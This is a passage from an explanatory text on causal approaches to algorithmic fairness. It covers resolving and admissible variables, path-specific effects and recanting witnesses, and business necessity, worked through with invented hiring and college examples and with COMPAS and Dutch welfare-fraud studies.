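In a loan example, gender influences education, and both influence salary. If a woman has more education than 60% of women, the program adapts her education to the level that exceeds that of 60% of men. It then finds her salary rank among women with her original education and adapts her salary to the one at the same rank among men with her adapted education. If education is resolving, the program leaves it unchanged and adapts only her salary.

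This assumes that a person would keep the same rank if their gender were different, which no data can confirm. If the assumption is wrong, the individual counterfactuals are wrong too, but it is still guaranteed at the group level that changing the attribute while holding the resolving variables fixed does not change the distribution of predictions. When a variable has only a few values, many people share a rank, so the program adapts some values at random. Two women with identical records may therefore get different adapted values.

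The choice of resolving variables also decides which statistical criterion the predictions satisfy. Plečko and Meinshausen show this for simple graphs with one feature X and no causes of the attribute:

| Graph | Resolving variable | Criterion satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| A → X → Y or A → Y → X | None | Statistical parity |
| A → Y → X | True outcome Y | Equalised odds |
| A → X → Y | Feature X | Calibration |

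Calibration applies predictive parity to predicted probabilities. It requires the outcome to be equally frequent in both groups among people with the same predicted probability. This holds here only if the model has learned the true probabilities.

The table can help in thinking about conflicts such as the one over COMPAS. Someone who demands equalised odds is in effect accepting the recorded outcomes as fair, while someone who is satisfied with calibration is accepting the recorded features as fair. Plečko and Meinshausen hope that people who agree on a causal graph might find it easier to agree on a criterion. People would still have to agree on which variables to label as resolving, and this can change with the purpose of a decision. Plečko and Meinshausen suggest that physical strength might be resolving when a company hires for heavy manual work, but not when a college recruits students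 for an athletics programme.

### Explanatory attributes and admissible variables

Other researchers have tried to get by with the labels alone, without a complete causal model. Faisal Kamiran, Indrė Žliobaitė and Toon Calders wrote in 2013 of explanatory attributes, which account for a legitimate part of the difference between groups. Binkyte, Gorla and Palamidessi (2024), in *BaBE*, describe the resulting criterion, now known as conditional statistical parity. With E for the explanatory attribute, it is

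$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, E=e) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, E=e) \quad \text{for every } e$$

Kamiran and colleagues edit or resample the training data until both groups have the same rate of favourable decisions at each value of E. Bickel's department-by-department comparison uses the same idea, and Kruskal's objection applies to both.

An invented college from Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Capuchin*, shows what can go wrong. It admits exactly those applicants who are qualified, and half the men and half the women are. For every 100 applicants of each sex, the numbers work out like this:

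| | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department A | 10 | 10 (100%) | 50 | 40 (80%) |
| Department B | 90 | 40 (44%) | 50 | 10 (20%) |

Both departments seem to favour men, although neither considers sex. Their admission rates for men and women differ because qualified men and qualified women chose departments differently. Changing decisions to equalise the rates within each department would mean rejecting some qualified men or admitting some unqualified women.

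Salimi and colleagues replace the comparison with interventions. The user marks as admissible the variables through which the attribute is allowed to influence the outcome, and all others are inadmissible. An algorithm is justifiably fair if changing the attribute by intervention does not change the outcome when interventions also fix any set of variables that includes all the admissible ones. The college passes this test because setting an applicant's department by intervention does not change their qualifications.

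The same test can detect discrimination that an overall comparison misses. In a second invented college, department A admits 80% of men and 20% of women, and department B does the reverse. Because most applicants of each sex choose the department that favours the other sex, the college admits 32% of both. Suppose the college selects by hobbies that match gender perfectly. An analyst who treats hobbies as a proxy and looks only at the total effect of changing them finds no discrimination, but would find it by holding the department fixed.

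Admissible variables play the same role in causal graphs as resolving variables. Salimi and colleagues prove that an algorithm is justifiably fair if every directed path from the attribute to the algorithm's output passes through an admissible variable. The converse also holds under faithfulness, which rules out exact cancellations.

"Interventional Fairness" adds a condition that an analyst can check without drawing the causal graph. If the outcome in the training data is independent of all inadmissible variables once the admissible ones are known, then any reasonably accurate model trained on all the admissible variables will be justifiably fair. The paper's program, Capuchin, inserts and deletes records until this independence holds, while changing the data as little as possible. On the Adult income data, one version removed almost half of the measured discrimination and reduced accuracy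 by 1%.

The drawback of having only two categories is that base variables have no category of their own. Unless the company marked the local job market as admissible, Capuchin would edit the data until the job market gave the model no information beyond what the admissible variables provide, even though migrant background does not influence the job market.

### When the legitimate quality is hidden

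Each of these methods assumes that the legitimate variable appears in the data. Often that variable is hidden, and the data contain only a measure of it that the attribute distorts. Binkyte and colleagues give the example of the SAT, which US colleges use to judge how skilled an applicant is. Scores also depend on whether the applicant could afford to retake the test, and Black students retake it less often than white students. Similarly, many US health systems use past medical spending to identify patients who need extra care. Black patients spend less for the same state of health, partly because they have less money and less trust in the medical system, so at the same predicted level of need they are sicker on average.

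Neither label is right for a measure that carries both acceptable and unacceptable influence. Suppose a job test Z depends on an applicant's true skill E and also directly on migrant background. The influence of background on the test through skill may be acceptable, while its direct influence is not. The analyst must either accept both influences by labelling the test resolving or reject both by withholding the label. The employer would like to treat skill as the resolving variable but cannot observe it.

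Binkyte and colleagues' method, BaBE, estimates the hidden quality from the measure. It needs one piece of outside knowledge, namely how likely each test result is for a person of given skill in each group. From this and the observed results, it first estimates how skill is distributed within each group, starting from an even distribution and improving the estimate step by step until it settles. Bayes' rule then gives the probable skill of each person:

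$$P(E=e \mid Z=z, A=a) = \frac{P(Z=z \mid E=e, A=a)\,P(E=e \mid A=a)}{P(Z=z \mid A=a)}$$

In an invented example, a test passes 90% of capable applicants who were born locally but only 60% of capable applicants with a migrant background, and it passes 10% of incapable applicants in both groups. Overall, 50% of locally born applicants and 35% of applicants with a migrant background pass. If q is the share of applicants with a migrant background who are capable, then 0.6q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.35, so q is 0.5. The same calculation for locally born applicants also gives 0.5. The groups are therefore equally skilled, and the whole gap in pass rates comes from the test. By Bayes' rule, an applicant who fails has a 31% chance of being capable if they have a migrant background, compared with 10% if they were born locally.

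Yet an employer who goes by the most likely skill level would reject everyone who fails, because 31% is below one half. The employer would still turn down capable applicants with a migrant background four times as often as capable locally born ones. A pass-or-fail result gives the employer too little information to correct for the test's bias. With graded scores, the employer could accept a lower score from the group that the test marks down.

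Binkyte and colleagues tested BaBE on graded scores in artificial data, where the bias lowered one group's scores by 20% and raised the other's by 2%. Almost nobody in the disadvantaged group could reach the acceptance threshold of 80 out of 100, so when decisions were based on the raw scores, almost all the qualified people accepted came from the other group. BaBE brought the difference in acceptance rates among qualified people close to zero. It also kept working when the distribution of skill in the disadvantaged group changed, whereas models trained to predict skill directly became less accurate.

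They also tested BaBE on health survey data from 8,243 Americans. The hidden quality was biological age, estimated from biomarkers, and the biased measure was age in years. BaBE again nearly equalised the rates at which it correctly identified Black and white people whose biological age was 75 or more. Two methods designed for statistical parity barely improved on using age in years. This is a fair test of the statistical estimate, but the example fits the causal account poorly, since neither a person's race nor the state of their body influences their date of birth.

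The outside knowledge is the hardest part to obtain. Binkyte and colleagues suggest examining a small sample of people in depth, or following how students perform after admission, including those whom one college rejected and another accepted. Both approaches require measuring skill by other means and assuming that the test distorts it in the same way elsewhere. If college grades are the measure of skill and instructors mark one group down, BaBE will treat that group's lower grades as lower skill.

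## Judging whole paths instead of single variables

An analyst who calls a variable resolving accepts all the influence that passes through it, which may be more than they intended. Suppose the hiring company's job test covers local building regulations. Locally born applicants tend to know these better, and the job requires that knowledge, so the company is willing to let background (A) affect the score through it. But a broken employment record (X) also lowers the score, and the company thinks that discrimination by other employers explains many of those records. It therefore wants to permit the path A → R → Y and forbid A → X → R → Y, although both go through the test R.

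Labelling the test as resolving leaves 3 unfair points in the hiring example, 1 along A → Y and 2 along A → X → Y. If the company permits only the path A → R → Y, the 3 points along A → X → R → Y also count as unfair, so 6 of the 10 points are unfair. None of the labellings considered so far gives 6, because a label on a variable applies to every path through it.

### Measuring the effect along one path

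To isolate one path, the analyst changes the attribute for that path and keeps it at its reference value for all the others. Consider an applicant with A = 1 whose job market and noise terms are all zero. The equations give an employment record of 2, a test score of 2 + 0.75 × 2 = 3.5 and a hiring score of 1 + 2 + 7 = 10. With A = 0, all three would be zero. The calculation for A → R → Y goes as follows:

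1. Compute the employment record with A = 0. It is 0.
2. Compute the test score with A = 1 but with that record. It is 2 + 0.75 × 0 = 2.
3. Compute the hiring score with A = 0, the record of 0 and the test score of 2. It is 2 × 2 = 4.

The permitted path therefore accounts for 4 of the applicant's 10 points, and the other 6 are unfair. If the company had classified the test as a resolving variable, it would have kept the actual test score of 3.5 in the last step. The result would have been 7, leaving only 3 unfair points.

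The second step uses a nested counterfactual, which is one counterfactual inside another. Let X(0) be the employment record an applicant would have with A = 0, and R(1, X(0)) the test score they would have with A = 1 and that record. The path-specific effect is then

$$E[Y(0, X(0), R(1, X(0)))] - E[Y(0, X(0), R(0, X(0)))]$$

Helwegen and colleagues use this formula on the same graph. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) gives one of the same form for a treatment that works through two successive mediators. No experiment could produce the situation in the first term, because nobody can have A = 1 for the test and A = 0 for everything else. Estimating that term requires the extra assumption that certain variables in different counterfactual situations are independent of each other.

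Judea Pearl used nested counterfactuals to define direct and indirect effects, and in 2005 Avin, Shpitser and Pearl showed when data can determine the effect along a chosen set of paths. Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser turned this into a fairness criterion in 2018 by requiring the average effect along the unfair paths to be zero or small. Silvia Chiappa's path-specific counterfactual fairness (2019) applies to individuals. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) formulates it as requiring a person's prediction to have the same distribution as it would if their attribute had been different only along the unfair paths. If every path is unfair, this is ordinary counterfactual fairness.

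The individual version is stricter than the average one. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (Nabi and Benkeser, 2024) derives the most accurate prediction whose average unfair effect is zero. That prediction could still harm many people along the forbidden path if it helped others equally. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two groups of equal size. In the first, a treatment's direct path causes harm that its path through a mediator cancels. In the second, the direct path helps and the path through the mediator cancels the benefit. The average direct effect is zero and nobody ends up worse off, yet the direct path harms half the population. Nobody could detect this from the outcome frequencies alone, because they are consistent with the direct path harming any share of people from none to half.

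*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) describes the simplest way to remove an unfair path from a prediction, which is to subtract the path-specific effect. The hiring company would subtract 6A from its score, giving the applicant above 4 instead of 10. Helwegen and colleagues instead change the model's inputs. If only A → R → Y is acceptable, they recompute each person's test score as if their employment record had the value it would take at A = 0. They then train the model on this recomputed score, the base variables and the inferred background factors. The model would receive a test score of 2 for this applicant instead of 3.5. This approach works with any prediction method, but it needs a good estimate of the equation for the test.

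### The recanting witness

Some selections of paths have effects that data cannot determine, however many people the dataset contains. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) studies a graph with the same four paths and turns them off one at a time. For the applicant whose other inputs are zero, the hiring score would fall like this:

| Paths still active | Nested counterfactual | Hiring score |
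|---|---|---|
| All four | Y(1, X(1), R(1, X(1))) | 10 |
| All except A → Y | Y(0, X(1), R(1, X(1))) | 9 |
| A → R → Y and A → X → R → Y | Y(0, X(0), R(1, X(1))) | 7 |
| A → R → Y | Y(0, X(0), R(1, X(0))) | 4 |
| None | Y(0, X(0), R(0, X(0))) | 0 |

Under standard assumptions, an analyst can use data to determine the average of every line except the third. The analyst can therefore learn that the two paths starting with A → X together contribute 9 − 4 = 5 points, but not that one contributes 2 and the other 3.

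The third line needs two versions of the same employment record. The hiring score uses the record the applicant would have with A = 0, while the test uses the one they would have with A = 1. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl called a variable in this position a recanting witness, since the attribute is set to one value on one path through it and a different value on another. To calculate the average, the analyst must know how the two records are related within the same person, but each person has only one of them.

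In an invented case, a company suspects fraud when an applicant's employment record and test result differ, so it accepts an application only if both are good or both are poor. Half the applicants with a migrant background and half of those born locally have good records, the test agrees with the record in 90% of cases, and background has no influence except through the record. In one population, background makes no difference to anyone's record. In another, it reverses everyone's record, so someone with a migrant background and a good record would have had a poor one if born locally, and vice versa. Both populations produce the same data, and would do so even if the company could assign backgrounds at random.

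Suppose that A → X → R → Y is permitted and A → X → Y is forbidden. To measure the forbidden path, the analyst combines the record an applicant would have with one background and the test result that would follow from the record they would have with the other background. In the first population, the two records are the same, so record and test still agree in 90% of cases and the forbidden path has no effect. In the second, record and test agree in 10% of cases, so the forbidden path changes the acceptance rate by 80 percentage points.

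*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) reports a result by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl that if the graph has no hidden variables and the noise terms are independent, data can determine a path-specific effect if and only if there is no recanting witness. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) describes a recanting witness as a variable that the attribute reaches along an active path and that has both an active and an inactive path to the outcome.

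*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) offers a more intuitive picture, in which each arrow leaving the attribute has its own copy of the attribute. The hiring graph has three such arrows, to X, R and Y, so setting each copy to 0 or 1 gives 8 combinations. But the graph's four paths have 16 possible subsets. The other 8 include only one of the two paths through A → X, and setting the copies cannot produce them because both paths depend on the same copy. Helwegen and colleagues reach the same conclusion for their graph, and say that the standard form of their method does not apply to these subsets.

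### What the resolving label asks for

Labelling the job test as resolving permits A → R → Y and A → X → R → Y but forbids A → Y and A → X → Y. This is the third line of the table above, which data cannot determine. The most natural way to translate "the test is resolving" into a path-specific effect therefore produces a recanting witness.

The earlier definitions avoid the problem by using interventions. Kilbertus and colleagues, as well as Salimi and colleagues, imagine setting the resolving or admissible variable from outside. If the company gives every applicant the same test score r, the test no longer depends on the employment record. Only one version of the record is then needed, the one that goes with the chosen value of A. The average hiring score is

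$$E[Y \mid do(A=a, R=r)] = \sum_{b,x} E[Y \mid a, b, x, r]\,P(x \mid a, b)\,P(b)$$

Every term on the right side of the formula can be computed from the data, provided that the dataset contains all the common causes of the test and the hiring score. The employment record is one of these causes, so the formula averages over the records of people in each group. In the hiring example, with the test fixed, changing A from 0 to 1 raises the score by 1 point directly and 2 points through the record, which gives the 3 unfair points found earlier.

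But this measures something different. In the company that checks for fraud, fixing every test result at "good" would mean accepting everyone with a good record, which is half of each group in both populations. The effect is therefore zero in both, even where the forbidden path-specific effect is 80 points. The result may also depend on which value r the analyst chooses, and then there is no single number to subtract from the total effect.

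In the hiring example, the company can separate the 2 points from the 3 because it knows its equations are linear. Local birth raises everyone's record by the same 2 points, so the separation doesn't depend on how the two versions of the record are jointly distributed. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation* (2025) points out that the theory of recanting witnesses concerns models that assume nothing about the form of the equations, while work on regression coefficients assumes linearity. An analyst who fits a linear model to real data will always get an answer for each path, but that answer depends partly on the assumption of linearity.

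Other researchers accept a range of possible values. *Causal Machine Learning* describes a method by Wu and colleagues that calculates bounds on a path-specific effect when data cannot determine it. In the fraud example, the bounds would run from 0 to 80 points, too wide to help the company much. Bounds can be more useful in practice, as in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, which considers the effect of age on COMPAS scores. If only the direct path is unfair, the effect lies between −0.4 and 9.8 percentage points, so age may have no unfair effect. If the unfair path runs through one of the mediators instead, the range is 5.1 to 24.3 points.

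*Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality* (2021) proposes a new definition of the effect, which data can determine even when there is a recanting witness. The paper objects that under the usual definition, adding an observed variable to the model can make an effect impossible to calculate, although more information ought to help. The objection has some force, but the new definition doesn't answer the original question of what would have happened to applicants if only one of the two paths had changed. The data can't answer that question because they are the same for both populations.

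Selection can also prevent an effect from being identified even when it looks identifiable on the graph. Most results on path-specific effects assume independent noise terms, and the way people enter a dataset can make those terms dependent. Nabi and Shpitser, and separately Chiappa, tested their methods on the Adult income data. According to *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness*, those experiments do not meet the conditions that guarantee their path-specific effects can be identified.

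### Permitted sets without a recanting witness

Many analysts would rather list permitted variables than permitted paths. A simple condition tells them which lists are safe. A set S of permitted variables is backward closed if, whenever it contains a variable, it also contains every direct cause of that variable that the attribute influences:

$$\text{pa}(V) \cap \text{De}(A) \subseteq S \quad \text{for every } V \in S$$

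Here pa(V) is the set of direct causes of V, and De(A) is the set of descendants of A. A path is permitted if it contains at least one variable in S. If S is closed, no variable outside S can come before a variable in S on a path from the attribute, so no variable has to take two values at once.

| Permitted variables | Unfair points in the hiring example | Backward closed? |
|---|---|---|
| Employment record | 5 | Yes |
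| Job test | 3 | No, because the record influences the test |
| Both | 1 | Yes |

The company would also have to permit the employment record to repair the second line, which would mean accepting 2 more points. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because data can also determine the effect when only A → R → Y is permitted, though that choice can't be expressed as a list of variables.

A reasonable court ruling can easily violate the condition. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a judge who lets COMPAS use a defendant's prior offences and the degree of the charge, but not their juvenile offences. If race influences juvenile offences, and these lead to more offences later, then the permitted set is not closed, and the data may not allow the separation the judge asked for.

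*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* uses the closure condition to control texts written by language models. In its main example, an analyst who needs fictional job applicants to test an employment service asks a model for a story about a 40-year-old woman, including her education, employment and salary. The analyst wants to remove the direct effects of sex on employment and salary but keep those that come through education. Sex affects education directly but not through any other variable, so the set containing only education is closed. This set permits both the direct path from education to salary and the path through employment.

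The program removes the forbidden effects from the data instead of instructing the language model to be fair. It adapts survey data on real people with fairadapt, draws a record from the adapted data and prompts the model to write a story with those values. If the story leaves out or changes a value, the program prompts the model again. When the researchers removed all effects, the 95% confidence interval for the remaining gap between groups included zero in all 20 comparisons (five outcomes for each of four language models). When they permitted effects through education in an artificial population, some of the salary gap between men and women remained, as intended. The results were similar for all four models, which is unsurprising because the program chose each record before a model put it into words.

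If the analyst permitted employment but not education, the set would not be closed. To produce an answer, the program would then rely on fairadapt's assumption that people keep their rank, which determines how the two versions of a variable are paired. In the fraud example, the program would pick the population in which background changes nobody's record, although the data fit the other population equally well.

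### How much a permitted path may carry

Permitting a path leaves open how strongly a model may use it. Suppose the hiring score is meant to predict job performance on the same scale, and each test point raises performance by 1.5 points. Local birth raises the test score by 2 points, so it raises performance by 2 × 1.5 = 3 points along the permitted path through the test. But the hiring score counts each test point twice, so it gives locally born applicants 2 × 2 = 4 points along that path.

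Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, note that earlier work on path-specific fairness required forbidden paths to carry nothing but set no rule for permitted ones. They propose that a permitted path should carry the same influence to the prediction as it carries to the actual outcome. If C(A, Y) is the effect of the attribute on the outcome along some path, and C(A, Ŷ) its effect on the prediction along the same path, then

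$$C(A, \hat{Y}) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the path is forbidden} \\ C(A, Y) & \text{if the path is permitted} \end{cases}$$

The permitted paths make up the business necessity set. The term comes from US discrimination law, but here it means only a list that marks each path as permitted or not. Under this rule, the company would have to reduce the test's weight from 2 to 1.5.

It is less clear why a permitted path must carry as large an effect as it does in reality. Plečko and Meinshausen set only an upper limit, and an employer who gave less weight to a skill that one group had fewer chances to learn would hardly seem to discriminate against that group. Plečko and Bareinboim themselves relax the rule in a later analysis of COMPAS. They find a smaller indirect effect in the scores than in actual reoffending and see no cause for concern, although this would violate the equation.

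Like equalised odds, the rule also uses the recorded outcome as its standard. If heavier policing inflates one group's arrest records, the rule requires a permitted path to pass on that effect in full. To avoid this, one would have to forbid the path or find a better measure of the outcome.

Removing one path can also disturb another. For example, if how much a good test score should count depends on the applicant's background, a company that removes the direct influence of background must also decide how much a test point should count. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) proves that one predictor can satisfy the requirements for both a forbidden and a permitted path if the forbidden path contains some variable, other than the attribute, at which the two paths do not interact.

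### Dividing the gap between groups

To apply the rule, Plečko and Bareinboim usually work with three broad pathways instead of individual paths. Let M stand for all the mediators together, and let Ŷ(1, M(0)) be the prediction for a person with A = 1 whose mediators have the values they would have with A = 0. With signs chosen so that the parts add up, the direct, indirect and spurious effects are

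$$DE = P(\hat{Y}(1, M(0))=1 \mid A=0) - P(\hat{Y}(0, M(0))=1 \mid A=0)$$

$$IE = P(\hat{Y}(1, M(1))=1 \mid A=0) - P(\hat{Y}(1, M(0))=1 \mid A=0)$$

$$SE = P(\hat{Y}(1, M(1))=1 \mid A=1) - P(\hat{Y}(1, M(1))=1 \mid A=0)$$

The first two lines are about the people with A = 0, whose attribute changes first along the direct path and then through the mediators. The third line is the spurious effect defined earlier, but with everyone's attribute set to 1 instead of 0. Adding the three lines cancels the middle terms and gives the observed gap, P(Ŷ=1 | A=1) − P(Ŷ=1 | A=0).

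The same division works for average scores. In the hiring example, the direct effect is 1 point, the indirect effect is 9 points and the spurious effect is zero. In the early-arrival example, the direct and indirect effects are the same, but the spurious effect is 3.5 points.

Treating all the mediators as one block avoids recanting witnesses, because the analyst does not separate the paths inside the block. Under the standard fairness model, the analyst can therefore determine all three effects from data. But the analyst must permit or forbid all the mediators together, and so cannot make a decision like the imaginary judge's.

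### From statistical parity to predictive parity

If the business necessity set is empty, all three effects must be zero, so their sum is zero and the prediction satisfies statistical parity. The reverse doesn't hold, because nonzero effects can cancel. The hiring company could close its 10-point gap by subtracting 10A from the score. Local birth would lower the score by 9 points for people with the same employment record and test result, while the paths through the record and the test would together raise it by 9.

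Plečko and Bareinboim prove in *Causal Fairness Analysis* that such cancellation is the normal result of optimising for parity. For linear models with randomly chosen coefficients, they consider the most accurate linear predictor that has no gap between groups. The probability that its direct, indirect and spurious effects are all zero is zero. They also apply three standard methods to the COMPAS data. All three greatly reduce the gap, but none reliably removes the separate effects.

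If the set contains every pathway, the prediction should reproduce all the differences found in reality. A model that has learned each person's true probability of the outcome does this. It is also calibrated, so it satisfies predictive parity.

The hiring example shows why predictive parity requires the model to pass on the attribute's full influence. Suppose the hiring score equals each applicant's expected performance, and a locally born applicant and one with a migrant background both score 18. Local birth adds 10 points to the first applicant's expected performance, so that applicant must have 10 fewer points from other sources. The two differences cancel, and both applicants should perform equally well. If the company drops the 10 points from its score, locally born applicants will outperform others with the same score by 10 points on average. Plečko and Bareinboim's formula for the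 predictive parity gap has a term for each of these two differences. In a linear model with an accurate predictor, one term is the total effect and the other is its negative.

The rule is less closely connected to predictive parity than to statistical parity, because it concerns only average effects. Suppose that 60% of borrowers in one group and 40% in another repay their loans, and a lender randomly predicts repayment for 60% of the first group and 40% of the second. With no mediators or confounders, the attribute has the same effect on the prediction as on repayment, so the lender follows the rule. But among the borrowers it predicts will repay, 60% in the first group and 40% in the second do so, which violates predictive parity. The connection is exact if the lender uses the most accurate predictor that follows the rule.

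Statistical parity and predictive parity cannot both hold unless the outcome is independent of the attribute. Plečko and Bareinboim call their work a reconciliation because it treats the two criteria as the ends of a range, with other business necessity sets in between. The criteria still conflict, but this framing helps show that the disagreement is about which pathways to permit.

### The COMPAS results

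Plečko and Bareinboim tested the rule on COMPAS by imagining a court that permits the spurious effect, which comes from age and gender, and forbids the direct and indirect effects of race. They compared actual reoffending within two years, COMPAS's predictions and a new predictor made with fairadapt. The figures below show how many percentage points each effect adds to the rate for non-White defendants compared with White ones, with 95% confidence intervals:

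| Effect | Actual reoffending | COMPAS | Adapted predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (forbidden) | −0.1 ± 2.6 | 6.0 ± 3.0 | −0.7 ± 1.1 |
| Indirect (forbidden) | 5.1 ± 1.2 | 7.7 ± 1.5 | 0.3 ± 2.0 |
| Spurious (permitted) | 3.2 ± 1.5 | 3.8 ± 1.6 | 2.8 ± 1.2 |

COMPAS fails on both forbidden effects, and the adapted predictor passes. The direct effect in COMPAS is the most damaging finding because race has no detectable direct effect on actual reoffending, so even a court that permitted every pathway would have reason to object to it. This conclusion depends on the list of mediators, since any influence of race through a mediator missing from the data would count as direct. Both predictors pass on the spurious effect because their figures do not differ significantly from the one for actual reoffending, but the intervals are so wide that this is weak evidence of equality.

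Plečko and Bareinboim then built predictors for four business necessity sets. With an empty set, the predictor came closest to statistical parity and was furthest from predictive parity. Permitting both the mediators and the confounders brought the predictor closest to predictive parity and furthest from statistical parity, and made it more accurate. Permitting the confounders alone made little difference. Even the largest set excluded the direct effect, so the experiment did not quite cover the full range, but this probably matters little when the direct effect on reoffending is close to zero.

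### From scores to decisions

A decision based on a score can break the rule even when the score follows it. In *Mind the Gap*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) describe a company that has hired 49% of its female applicants and 51% of its male applicants. A model that uses only gender correctly predicts a hiring probability of 0.49 for every woman and 0.51 for every man. If the company then hires everyone above 0.5, it hires all the men and none of the women, which widens the gap from 2 percentage points to 100.

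They therefore distinguish two kinds of business necessity. Both require a permitted path to have the same effect on the score as on the actual outcome. Weak necessity also requires that turning the score into a yes-or-no decision adds nothing to the effect along that path. Strong necessity sets no limit on what this step adds. In the example, the company satisfies the strong version if the influence of gender is permitted. To satisfy the weak version, it would have to hire 49% of the women and 51% of the men, choosing them at random because it knows nothing else about them.

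Turning scores into decisions can also shift influence from one path to another. Suppose that half the women and 70% of the men who apply to a company have a doctorate. The company scores applicants by their probability of doing well, which is 0.1 for women without a doctorate and 0.2 for men without one. A doctorate adds 0.5. The average score is 0.35 for women and 0.55 for men, a gap of 20 percentage points, of which 10 are direct and 10 come through the doctorate. If the company hires everyone who scores above 0.5, it hires exactly the people with doctorates. The gap in hiring rates is still 20 points, but all of it comes through the doctorate. If that path is permitted, its effect passes under strong necessity and fails under weak necessity. If the direct path is forbidden, the company fails under both, because the rule requires the direct effect to be zero on the score as well as on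 the decision. That seems too strict when the score has no other use and gender has no direct effect on who gets hired.

On the COMPAS data, Plečko and Bareinboim found that a cut-off at a 50% risk of reoffending noticeably changed all three effects. They also studied intensive care patients at a Boston hospital, where a model selects the highest-risk half of patients for closer monitoring. The direct effect of race made African American patients less likely to be selected, and the cut-off increased this effect. The indirect and spurious effects worked in the opposite direction. Most of the increase in the direct effect came from a small minority of patients.

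## A test on Dutch welfare data

Helwegen and colleagues used base and resolving variables together on the records of Dutch welfare recipients, some of whom had received money they were not entitled to. They wanted to know how well a model could predict unlawful welfare while ignoring some or all of ethnicity's influence. The work began as a master's thesis in partnership with the City of Amsterdam. Van der Sangen writes in *Study on fair algorithms for policy-making* that a large Dutch municipality had recently provoked protests by using algorithms to look for welfare fraud in neighbourhoods with many migrants.

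### The three steps of FairTrade

The method, called FairTrade, starts with a causal graph. Helwegen and colleagues based theirs on the literature and on conversations with welfare researchers, data specialists and enforcement staff, and used the data only to check the independences that the graph implies. They chose the most detailed of their three graphs. It contains ethnicity (A), hidden background factors (H), base variables (B), resolving variables (R), the outcome (Y) and all other covariates (X).

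The second step estimates the hidden factors and the strength of each arrow with a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learn together. One network, the encoder, reads a person's record and estimates a short list of numbers that stand for the hidden factors, with a range of probable values for each. The other, the decoder, tries to rebuild the record from them. In FairTrade, the decoder follows the graph. It predicts X from A, B and H, then R from those three and X, and finally Y from everything. Training maximises the following quantity, summed over all people:

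$$E_q[\log p(x \mid a,b,h) + \log p(r \mid a,b,x,h) + \log p(y \mid a,b,x,r,h)] + E_q[\log p(h) - \log q(h \mid a,b,x,r)]$$

Here q is the encoder's estimate of the hidden factors. The first part is large when the decoder assigns high probability to the record's actual values. The second part penalises the encoder for departing from p(h), a standard distribution that is the same for everyone. This pushes the hidden factors towards independence from ethnicity, which the graph requires. The encoder never receives the outcome, so it can also be used for people whose outcome is still unknown. To see how a record would look with a different ethnicity, the analyst holds H and B fixed, changes A and runs the decoder again.

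In the third step, the analyst trains a separate network to predict the outcome and enforces the labels by choosing its inputs. If no influence of ethnicity is acceptable, the network receives only H and B. If only the path A → R → Y is acceptable, it also receives R*, the resolving variables recomputed with X at its reference value, as the job test was in the hiring example. Helwegen and colleagues separate this step from the second because a network trained both to learn the causal effects and to satisfy the restrictions might exaggerate the influence along the permitted paths.

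The researchers first tried the method on medical data about 767 premature infants, with outcomes generated by a known formula, so they knew the right answer. When they removed the sensitive attribute from the inputs, the predictions for the two groups overlapped, while the difference caused by a medical treatment remained. This was the intended effect, although the autoencoder reproduced too few extreme outcomes.

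### The records and their labels

The main experiment used 94,274 profiles, up from about 11,000 in the thesis version that van der Sangen describes. Each profile combined municipal, police, tax and debt records held by Statistics Netherlands. Ethnicity was either "western" or "non-western", based on where the person was born or, for people born in the Netherlands, where their parents were born.

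The outcome was 1 if a municipality had demanded repayment of unlawful welfare, and 0 otherwise. Helwegen and colleagues call people with an outcome of 1 convicted, but some of them may not have known that they had no right to the money. The people with an outcome of 0 include anyone whose violation nobody discovered. All the violations in the data were decided after January 2015, and all the other variables date from before then. With later data, the model could have recognised violators by the drop in their income after a municipality stopped their welfare.

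| Label | Variables |
|---|---|
| Base | Partner's gender; change in purchasing power over the past year |
| Resolving | Involvement in weapons, drug or other crime; repeat offending; partner under supervision for excessive debt |
| Other | Age, education, income, number of foreign parents, other benefits, household type, property value |

The base labels for partner's gender and purchasing power are both questionable. The entries for partner's gender also show whether a person has a partner, and the rate of having one may differ between ethnic groups. Purchasing power falls when someone loses a job, which can happen because an employer is prejudiced. Helwegen and colleagues did check for independence, and they removed the base label from age as a result. But their published list of variables includes partner's gender twice, once as a base variable and once as an ordinary covariate.

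The number of foreign parents causes a different problem, because it is an ordinary covariate that overlaps with the definition of ethnicity. A person born in the Netherlands to two Dutch parents cannot count as non-western. A model that receives all the covariates but not ethnicity therefore still has much of the information about ethnicity.

### Accuracy and parity

Helwegen and colleagues trained the final predictor with five sets of inputs. They repeated each experiment 20 times, setting aside a different 9,000 people for testing in each run. To measure parity, they compared the share of people the model flags in each of the two ethnic groups. Their parity score is 1 minus the difference between those shares, so a score of 0.95 means a gap of 5 percentage points.

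| Inputs | Accuracy | Parity score | Gap in flagging (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.547 ± 0.005 | 0.981 ± 0.008 | 1.9 |
| H, B | 0.586 ± 0.005 | 0.977 ± 0.008 | 2.3 |
| H, B, R* | 0.584 ± 0.005 | 0.978 ± 0.008 | 2.2 |
| H, B, R, X | 0.668 ± 0.006 | 0.964 ± 0.011 | 3.6 |
| H, B, R, X, A | 0.668 ± 0.006 | 0.949 ± 0.012 | 5.1 |

Half the people in the sample were violators, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model with hidden factors and base variables, which is counterfactually fair if the assumptions hold, improves on guessing by about half as much as the model with all inputs. Ordinary models without fairness restrictions reached accuracies of 0.683 to 0.691, so FairTrade loses a little accuracy even when it uses all inputs.

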